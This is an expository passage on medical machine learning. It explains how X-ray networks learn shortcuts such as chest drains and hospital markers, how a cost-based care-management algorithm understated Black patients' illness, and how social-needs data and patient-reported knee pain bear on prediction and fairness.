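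A hip fracture model that Gale and others had built in Adelaide did no worse on the same test, scoring 0.99 with and without matching. In a preprint of the study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) suggest several reasons. The Adelaide team had first trained a network to find the hip joint and zoom in on it, and had kept that area at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai images were shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and the filters in the Mount Sinai network came from a model trained on everyday photographs. A thin crack may not have been visible at that resolution, in which case the network could rely only on the circumstances. The test was also less strict for the Adelaide model, because its data contained fewer characteristics to match on.

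A shortcut of this kind can mislead even when it makes the model more accurate. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen will count the fall twice if they combine that knowledge with a model score that already reflects signs of the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's details as if they were independent evidence. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but a more practical problem is that the radiologist cannot tell how much of the score is new information.

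### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Doctors take further X-rays after inserting the drain, and the radiologists' reports still mention the pneumothorax. Software that turns the reports into labels therefore gives the same label to an untreated emergency and a recovering patient.

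Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested how chest drains affected the detection of pneumothorax by a network trained on the NIH films. A radiologist reviewed examples of the network's errors, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then marked which test films showed one. Of the pneumothorax cases, 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and its PPV was 90% and 60% respectively. The overall AUROC of 0.87 matched other researchers' published results.

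A network that recognises pneumothorax by the chest drain is like a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders, because the drain is there only if someone has already made the diagnosis. The network did worse on patients without a drain, for whom a diagnosis would have been useful. Part of that gap may arise because small collapses are harder to see and doctors can leave them undrained. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found an effect that the size of the collapse cannot explain. In two collections of films, networks gave higher pneumothorax scores when a drain was present, whether or not the film was labelled as pneumothorax.

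Testing at another hospital would probably not expose this shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that identifies cases by the drain will keep its high AUROC there too. Zech and colleagues had warned that models relying on common medical practice might transfer well and still have little clinical value.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" to describe cases where a label covers distinct, unmarked groups and a model's average performance hides its failure in one of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. The Adelaide hip fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a hurried doctor is also more likely to miss.

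### COVID-19 films from two different sources

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on a chest X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several of these teams had taken their positive and negative films from entirely separate sources. They reproduced the typical set-up with 408 positive images, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH, which dated from 2015 or earlier, before the disease existed. Any difference between the two sources, such as an arrow drawn on a journal figure, predicted the label perfectly.

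The team assembled a second set from one region of Spain, where the positive and negative X-rays came from more similar sources. They trained networks on each set and tested them on both. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports the results.

| Training films | AUROC on new films from the same set | AUROC on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
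| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs showed the same kind of drop, including three designed specifically for COVID-19. The drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so it can't be explained only by infected patients in Spain whose lungs looked clear on X-ray.

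The researchers then produced saliency maps, which colour each pixel according to how much it contributed to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the metal letters, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. To confirm that the letters mattered, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's predicted risk of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive films, also raised the predicted risk.

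DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance had disappeared at the new hospitals, and they argued that some of the rest must also come from shortcuts that worked in both places. For example, men were more likely than women to be positive in both datasets, and a network can easily detect a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. The claim about the remaining performance is an inference, because the team showed that the networks could use such information but did not measure how much they did.

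### Race and other things radiologists cannot see

Radiologists can see a metal letter or a chest drain once someone points it out. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks can also be trained to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian, which radiologists cannot do. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospital system that supplied the training films and 0.96 to 0.98 on those from other systems. It was 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.84 for mammograms.

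The researchers tried to work out what the networks were responding to. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases with at most 0.61. The networks' AUROC stayed at 0.94 or higher after the researchers removed information about bone density from the images. The networks could also predict race from cropped or blurred images. No single region or level of detail accounted for the result, so there was no obvious feature to remove from the images.

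*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including those from another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly to the other institution. The researchers attribute the race predictions to characteristics that differ between racial groups in the patient population. Whether a model can predict race may therefore depend on the type of image, and how models do so from X-rays remains unexplained.

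Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease and retrained just its last layer to predict race, which it did with an AUROC of 0.86. The network therefore contained information about race, but this does not show that the information affected any diagnosis. If it did, a radiologist checking one film at a time would not notice, although a hospital that records race could by comparing error rates between groups.

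### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether such information affects diagnoses and whether removing it helps in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; journal version 2024). They trained 3,456 networks on films from Boston to detect four findings, and compared how often each network missed disease in different groups. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was as large as 30 percentage points. Networks whose internal features contained more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps. The correlation for age was 0.82 when the task was to recognise films with nothing wrong.

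The team tried two main corrections. Reweighting makes errors on small or badly served groups count for more during training. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. Both worked well at the Boston hospital. For enlarged hearts, they closed a gap of about 20 points between age groups with little change in AUROC. In some tasks, however, the fairer networks were less well calibrated, so a predicted risk of 30% no longer corresponded to the same actual risk in each group.

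The improvement in fairness often failed to carry over to other sites. The researchers compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of finding and patient group. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. For example, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that error rate was higher by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

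Yang and colleagues found that the models containing the least information about patients' demographic groups were often the fairest at new sites. This gives developers a better way to choose a model than picking the one that was fairest at the site where it was trained. The pattern may not hold for a particular model, so a hospital would still have to measure error rates on its own patients.

### Ways to find a shortcut

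Testing at other hospitals reveals shortcuts that differ from place to place, as it did for pneumonia and COVID-19. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, when tested at outside sites. Sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests, so the usual effect of moving a model was more false alarms. But an external test won't reveal a shortcut that both hospitals share, such as the chest drain.

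Comparing results between subgroups can catch those, provided someone has recorded the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to identify them. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but this is slow and misses any they don't think of. A radiologist can look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the drains were found, though a rare and dangerous subgroup might produce too few errors to notice. A program can also group images with similar internal features and compare error rates between the groups.

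Clustering worked for the drains, which were present in 17% of the pneumothorax films in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It did not separate the subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so an unusual scanner setting may harm accuracy without showing up in the features that the program sorts. That can't be true of every shortcut, because in the pneumonia study the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the network's features than pneumonia did.

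Saliency maps helped to expose the COVID-19 networks' shortcuts, but only because the researchers examined many maps and then altered the images to test what the maps suggested. Several earlier teams had published one to three maps each and reported no problem, although their training data had the same flaw. A map also shows only which parts of an image influence the network's output. It can highlight a metal letter, but it cannot isolate the effect of a patient's sex, which changes the whole image. If it highlights the lungs, it cannot show whether the network is responding to disease.

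Another approach tests the training data before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect one specific difference, such as sharpness or contrast, between positive and negative films. If such a "detective" can tell the two groups apart, a diagnostic model could use the same difference as a shortcut. The detectives found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. They can find only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to train them for.

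### Ways to remove one

DeGrave and colleagues removed most of the letters, a known shortcut, by cropping the films to the central 75%, but the COVID-19 networks did no better at new hospitals. The networks probably relied on other differences between the sources instead. Randomly flipping and rotating the training films raised the external AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 for one set, a change that could easily be due to chance, and made no difference for the other. Zooming in on the relevant part of the body may have helped the Adelaide hip model, but nobody has tested that step separately from the other differences between the two studies.

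DeGrave and colleagues got a larger improvement from better data. They built a third set in which the positive and negative films came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about one twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish set, yet networks trained on it scored 0.80 on the films from papers, websites and NIH, up from 0.70 before. The saliency maps concentrated more on the lungs but still showed some attention to other areas.

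Training on films from many hospitals helps for a similar reason, but only if the disease rate does not depend heavily on the hospital. The 2025 review lists training on data from several centres among the things that improved results at outside sites. The experiment with equal and unequal pneumonia rates shows how the same step can make results worse. If a developer adds films from a hospital full of very ill patients to a collection from healthy outpatients, the model gains a new shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also notes that more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, and offers free software that checks a collection of films and picks out a sample for people to inspect.

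### Models that read both images and text

Newer medical systems include vision-language models, which accept an image together with a written question. Developers train them on far larger and more varied collections than the networks described above, which might make any one hospital's habits less useful for prediction. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medical models on chest X-rays and found that good average accuracy hid failures on particular diagnoses.

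The researchers designed that study to account for earlier mistakes. Because the NIH labels include patients whom doctors had already treated, they repeated their main test on films in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings, so that differences between groups could not just reflect which diseases each group had. Their results show that current models can still have serious failures that averages hide, but a model can fail on a diagnosis without using a shortcut. To show that these models use shortcuts, researchers would have to change the suspected clue while keeping the signs of disease the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the metal letters.

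## Spending used as a measure of medical need

The chest X-ray networks were trained to predict the right thing but often relied on the wrong clues. An algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help had nearly the opposite fault. It predicted spending well from sensible inputs, but the health systems wanted to know who was ill.

The extra help comes from "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex long-term illnesses. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that these programmes offer specially trained nurses and more primary care visits to prevent serious complications. They are expensive, so places are scarce. Ideally places would go to the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the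 patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Developers like to use cost as the label because it combines a year of appointments, drugs and hospital stays in one number. The economist and physician Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Sicker people also tend to cost more. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* notes that even the researchers who exposed the problem considered cost a reasonable choice in some respects.

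### Equal scores, unequal health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses data that outsiders rarely get: a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later costs and health. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients who received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance contracts under which the health system shares the financial risk of their care.

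The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

With *R* for the score and *H* for a patient's health in the year that followed, the researchers tested whether

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White].

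Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more signs of poorly controlled illness than White patients with the same score.

To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced relatively healthy White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody choosing patients in advance could fully know, so the 46.5% figure does not show what a corrected algorithm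 would achieve, although it is often quoted that way.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

When the researchers repeated the test with cost instead of health, the algorithm did well, and care for Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Averages for the whole sample may explain both results. Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They had fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

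An illness generates costs only if somebody treats it. A patient who can't get time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors may miss appointments, and so miss the tests and prescriptions that would have followed. If each chronic condition led to $3,000 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor and $2,000 for people who can't, a patient with three conditions and poor access would have the same annual spending as a patient with two conditions and easy access.

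| Access to care | Chronic conditions | Next year's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | $12,000 |
| Poor | 4 | $8,000 |
| Poor | 6 | $12,000 |

A model that predicted all three costs to the dollar would rank the second patient below the first, although they are equally ill. If the programme accepted anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, people with easy access to care would qualify with four conditions, while people with poor access would need six. A better algorithm or more data wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect.

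If equal scores meant equal costs, a Black patient with 4.8 conditions at the cut-off cost as much as a White patient with 3.8, so spending per condition was roughly a fifth lower for the Black patient.

A model is usually called unfair when it makes more errors about its own label, or more harmful ones, for one group than for another. The X-ray networks that missed disease more often in some age groups were unfair in this way, and developers can detect this by comparing predictions with labels in each group. The cost algorithm has a different fault and would pass that check. Finding its fault required a measure of health other than the label, and a decision about what the programme was for. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity.

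Fairness methods can still reduce the harm. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models trained on national survey data to predict high spending. Simple corrections reduced the difference in health between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions. But a correction for race helps only the groups it covers, so a White patient who gets little care because she lives two hours from the nearest clinic would still look healthier than she is.

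Cost is the right label for an insurer setting next year's budget, just as the unedited pneumonia model was right for an insurer forecasting deaths. The health system in the study also had a financial interest in its patients' spending. Its mistake was using the cost forecast to rank patients by medical need.

### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. None used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

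| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it had been trained to find, but the differences in the first three columns were modest. The conditions model captured nearly as much of the avoidable cost as the total cost model did. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, however. The resulting 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a new label can achieve than the 46.5% from the simulation.

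A re-audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), supports the main result. It compared two simple, otherwise identical models, one predicting cost and the other the number of conditions. Training on the number of conditions substantially reduced the racial gap. The difference between the two models was 0.47 conditions, in a cohort that averaged 1.35 per person.

Counting conditions can also miss illness, because a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Black patients in the 2019 study also had more undiagnosed illness, the count of conditions understated how much sicker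 they were. Patients' own reports of their health, which some developers have used as labels, depend less on diagnosis.

Developers can compare candidate labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* shows how to do this with the same three labels, using the records of only 1,024 patients, half of them Black.

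### What the doctors and the manufacturer did

Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said that programmes should consider many things besides the cost model, most importantly the doctor's expertise.

The 2019 study had some evidence that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. About 1.3% of the sample had joined the programme, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if the health system had enrolled people at random from each band of scores, at the same rates. Choosing the people with the most predicted conditions within each band would have raised it to 26.9%, and ignoring the cost score altogether would have raised it to 29.2%.

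The people who joined were also no sicker than a random draw from the same bands, judging by their share of all active conditions (3.3% against 3.4%). The doctors may still have chosen well. A doctor may know that one patient would welcome a weekly call from a nurse and that another already has a daughter who manages the pills. Patients can also decline. The data did not contain such reasons, so the simulations could not include them.

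After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

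This result came from an experiment, although it is sometimes described as a repair to the product. The paper says only that the researchers and the company hoped to include such improvements in a future version. Obermeyer stressed that the problem was not confined to one algorithm or company, and NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the team offered other organisations free help with their own algorithms.

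### How rarely anyone codes a social need

If poor access to care lowers spending on sick people, one response is to give the model data about their circumstances. The obvious source is diagnosis codes for social needs, one of which might have recorded that Mrs Doyle had no way home, but hospitals rarely use them. *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts, 2025) examined 7.07 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, who were in hospital in 2022. Only 2.1% had any such code for their first stay of the year. Among patients whose incomes were low enough for full Medicaid cover as well, the figure was 3.7%.

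Z-codes are also rare in other groups. DHInsights cites a share of 0.8% among commercially insured people in 2022, twice the share in 2016. *Use of Social Determinants of Health Z-Codes in Hand Trauma Patients* reports a rise from 0.4% of surgical patients in 2015 to 4.1% in 2025. Use also varies by type of need. *Hospital use of common Z-codes for Medicare fee-for-service beneficiaries, 2017–2021* found low use by hospitals in four of five areas of need, with housing the exception.

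Social needs are far more common than the codes for them. The National Academies' *The Health Record in Depth* (2024) describes a study of more than 35,000 patients at clinics that serve people on low incomes, in which almost 30% reported at least one social risk when asked. Some of the missing information is in the written notes, and software can extract it. In a 2022 survey of US physicians, 81% said they described social circumstances in free text and 46% said they used the codes. Since only one or two patients in a hundred have such a code, most of the doctors who use the codes probably do so only occasionally.

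Patients with a code are not a random sample of those in need. Chatterjee and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital and found codes for 2.8% of those with the least serious other illnesses and 1.5% of those with the most serious. The gap was wider among the low-income patients, at 4.8% against 1.6%. Staff treating a very sick person may have no time to ask about rent. Of patients admitted mainly for mental illness or disability, 19.2% had a code, compared with 0.7% of surgical patients. Patients with two or more hospital stays in the previous year were also more likely to have a code than those with none.

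Asking every patient the same questions would reduce these differences, but screening in a clinic still misses people who never get there. *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes* points out that the families with the greatest needs often struggle to attend because they lack transport or stable housing, or have other people to care for. Missing information in the record can also exclude people from useful services. At the National Academies workshop, Guilherme Del Fiol described a trial that searched records for patients whose family history qualified them for genetic testing. Staff had recorded a family history about half as often for patients from historically marginalised groups, so the search could not find many who might have qualified.

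Rules can make the data more complete. Julia Adler-Milstein told the same workshop that the fullest source of social data at her California hospital was the nurses' admission questions, largely because the state required nurses to record every patient's housing status. At the federal level, Medicare's 2025 payment rule gave hospitals a financial reason to code unstable housing, as *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* notes. But its 2026 rule removed the requirement for hospitals to report how many inpatients they screen for social needs and how many screen positive, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). ICD10monitor's *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule* reports the same change for outpatient departments, rural emergency hospitals and surgical centres.

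### Do social data improve predictions?

Because individual data are so sparse, many researchers instead use the patient's address to look up neighbourhood census figures on poverty, housing and transport, and give these to the model. This covers nearly everyone, but it assigns the neighbourhood's average to each resident. In the study of 35,000 clinic patients, 42% of those who reported a social risk lived in areas that did not count as disadvantaged.

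Neighbourhood deprivation is often associated with worse outcomes. In *Increased social deprivation index scores are associated with 180-day readmissions*, a 2025 study of acute heart failure, the odds of readmission were 52% higher for each standard deviation increase in deprivation. But the final analysis adjusted for little besides age, sex and hospital, so it doesn't show whether adding deprivation would improve a model that already had a patient's test results and medical history.

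Mittal, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery*, predicting which of 1,015 patients would return to hospital within 90 days of neck surgery. The best model using 88 clinical features had an AUROC of 0.646. Adding five measures of neighbourhood vulnerability gave 0.635, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, the AUROC was 0.618 without the social measures and 0.574 with them.

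Neighbourhood socioeconomic status was among the features that most influenced the model's predictions, even though including the social measures made them no better. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*, a 2026 study, found that combining clinical and social data gave the most accurate model, which was particularly useful for finding high-risk patients from disadvantaged backgrounds. The paper also emphasises how much the social features contributed to the model's output, but the spine study shows that features can strongly influence a model's output without improving its predictions. The relevant test is to compare accuracy with and without the social features.

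The null result may have arisen because only 157 of the spine patients returned to hospital, too few to reveal a small improvement. The clinical features may also have already carried some of the social information. Length of stay was one of the strongest of these features, and Mrs Doyle's extra night shows how a missing lift can lengthen a stay.

The labels may also be part of the problem. The spine study's other outcome was the number of visits, scans and procedures after discharge. Adding social data didn't improve predictions of that number either. Like spending, it measures the care people received. A patient who needed a scan but couldn't get to the hospital would count as having needed less care.

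More detailed social data may do better. *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction in All of Us* (Cromer, Hysong and colleagues, 2026) describes risk scores for nine chronic conditions, built from survey answers by participants in a large US research programme. Combining individual answers with neighbourhood data improved many of the scores. Income and education captured most of the useful information, so a hospital might not need a long questionnaire. The study predicted common diseases and did not test how much social data add to a full clinical record when a patient is about to leave hospital.

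### Should a model know that a patient is poor?

Even accurate social data can harm the person they describe. A note that someone is homeless can change how the next doctor treats their complaint of pain. Codes for social circumstances also go on the hospital's claim, so if a patient tells a nurse about losing their home, an insurer may find out too. Some people will reasonably prefer not to answer questions about their circumstances, and they will miss out on help if a programme gives places only to people who answer.

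A model may also learn to underestimate the risk to poor patients. In Chatterjee and colleagues' data, 4.2% of patients with a social-needs code died within 30 days of discharge, compared with 5.1% of those without one. Patients with a code tended to be younger and less seriously ill, and adjusting for age removed most of the difference. After further adjustment for sex, race and other illnesses, they were slightly more likely to die. A model without good data on age and illness would treat a recorded social need as a sign of lower risk, much as the pneumonia models treated asthma.

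When a model is trained to predict cost, adding social data can make it worse at ranking patients by need, even if the data are complete and correct. Suppose that, in the example with $3,000 and $2,000 of care per condition, half of the patients at every level of illness have poor access. A model given only the number of conditions will predict $2,500 per condition and so rank everyone correctly by illness. If it is also given data on access, it will predict cost perfectly but rank patients with poor access below equally ill patients with good access. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisited the care-management case and found a similar effect: among models trained to predict cost, leaving out some inputs could improve both fairness and accuracy in finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

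Those who favour using social data reply that the label is at fault. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others, which argues that race and postcode can improve a model that predicts the right target, but that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. The commercial algorithm is good evidence that a biased target is enough to cause bias, since it never used race. But the kitchen-sink result shows that the choice of inputs can still make a biased label more or less harmful, so a developer who can't replace a cost label should be wary of adding social data.

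The effect of a high score also depends on how the hospital uses it. If the score prompts a nurse's visit, a model that accounts for the risks of poverty will direct help to poor patients. If surgeons use the same score to decide who is fit for an operation, they may deny poor patients treatment because earlier patients like them went home to bad housing and little follow-up care. The forecast could be accurate in both cases, but in the second, the right response might be better support after surgery.

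Hospitals can also collect social data without giving them to a model. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' race to discover the bias in an algorithm that did not use it, and a hospital could check in the same way whether people with transport problems are sicker than others with equal scores. A nurse who learns that a patient has no transport can arrange it, whether or not that information would improve a model's AUROC. Adler-Milstein was more doubtful about using existing records to decide who qualifies for services. Her team asked patients about their social needs and found that most of those needs were missing from their records.

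## What patients report about pain and suicidal thoughts

Patients can supply some of what the record lacks if somebody asks them. A patient-reported outcome is a measure of health based on the patient's own answers, such as a pain score or a depression questionnaire. Developers can give a model these answers as an input, or use them as the label so that it learns to predict what patients report instead of what doctors wrote. Research on knee pain has used them as a label and found signs of pain in X-rays that the standard medical grade misses. Research on suicide has used them as an input. In one emergency department, a questionnaire predicted suicide attempts better than clinicians did, and adding the clinicians' judgement barely improved the predictions.

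### Knee pain that the X-ray grade does not explain

Osteoarthritis, in which a joint gradually breaks down, affects the knees of about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists usually grade its severity from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe) on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, based on bony spurs, hardened bone and a narrowed gap between the bones. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in the 1950s from white British patients.

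The knee osteoarthritis grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with a grade of 0 are in severe pain, and some with a grade of 4 have none. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. They may have damage that the grade doesn't measure, or something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse. The explanation affects what doctors offer, because surgery and physiotherapy treat the knee, while psychological support addresses causes outside it.

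In 2021, Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Ziad Obermeyer, who also worked on the spending algorithm study, tested the first explanation. They used X-rays from a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. At each visit, patients also completed a survey about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, scored from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict the pain score from the X-ray and, as secondary targets, the radiologists' grades and measurements. They tested it on the other 1,295 patients, of whom 16% were Black.

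Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the others on average. To find how much of this gap a measure of severity could explain, the researchers fitted the formula

pain score = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity,

where *group* is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of *b* is the gap that remains between patients with equal severity. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the severity and once with the network's prediction, then repeated both for income (below $50,000 a year or not) and education (no college degree or a degree).

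| Groups compared | Gap in points | Gap after adjusting for grade | Gap after adjusting for network | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

These percentages describe differences between groups. Across individual knees, the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The network would therefore be a poor substitute for asking a patient whether her knee hurts, but it could be useful when a doctor doubts her account because the X-ray looks normal.

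### Is the pain in the knee?

Predicting pain from a knee X-ray does not prove that the pain comes from the knee, because an X-ray also contains information about the person. Networks can recognise a patient's race even from an X-ray of the hand. A network that recognised Black patients and had learned that they report more pain would shrink the gap without finding any damage. The argument that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain is in the knee and not in the head appears in slides on the study from the National Academies. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, overstated the result when it presented the work as a definitive answer to the question.

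Pierson's team checked for this. The network predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group, and adjusting for all three weakened its predictions only slightly. When the researchers trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained 31% of the racial gap on average, against 7% for the grade. So the network had learned real information about pain, but these checks don't show how much of the 43% came from recognising race.

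In another, more informative experiment, the team trained a network without any Black patients. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers took the difference as evidence that diverse training data help a network find damage that matters in Black patients. It could also mean that the mixed networks had learned to associate race with pain. The network trained without Black patients had little chance to learn this association, so a fifth is the safer estimate of how much of the gap the knee itself explains.

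The team could not say which features of the knee the network used, and called for tests in other populations. Even if the result holds, it leaves more than half of the racial gap unexplained. Two arthritis researchers at UNC School of Medicine who had no part in the study said that social and psychological causes, including stress caused by racism, also need attention, according to the school's summary of a newsletter report that quotes them.

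Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) separately repeated part of the work by Pierson's team in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. They trained their own network on 36,940 pairs of X-rays and pain scores, using images of 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than those Pierson's team used. In 10,699 pairs from other patients, the network explained 14% of the variation in pain. It identified 404 of 710 painful knees with a grade of 0. At a similar pain threshold across all grades, it caught 62% of the painful knees but wrongly flagged 39% of the others. It recognised only 13 of 88 knees that had a grade of 4 but little pain.

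Both teams used patients from the same study, so the second result shows that other researchers can find the signal in these X-rays, but it doesn't show that the signal exists in other populations. Hill and colleagues measured how well X-rays predict pain in general but did not test whether their model explained the racial gap.

### Who might be offered surgery

Doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with a high grade, although formal guidelines require only some visible damage. In the US study, Black patients had 22% lower odds of having knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of taking opioids.

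Pierson's team simulated a rule that qualified a knee for surgery if it was severely painful and had a grade of at least 3. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. The team then replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the total number of knees classed as severely damaged the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified doubled to 22%, and the share that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. For lower-income patients, the share that qualified rose only from 10% to 13%.

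"Severe pain" here meant a score of 86.1 or lower. Hill and colleagues use that cut-off for any symptomatic pain and call pain severe only when the score is below 50, as it was for fewer than 5% of their test knees. Many of the newly eligible patients may therefore have had pain too mild for an operation. A network trained on pain can identify painful knees, but the simulation can't show whether surgery would have helped these patients, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whom to operate on.

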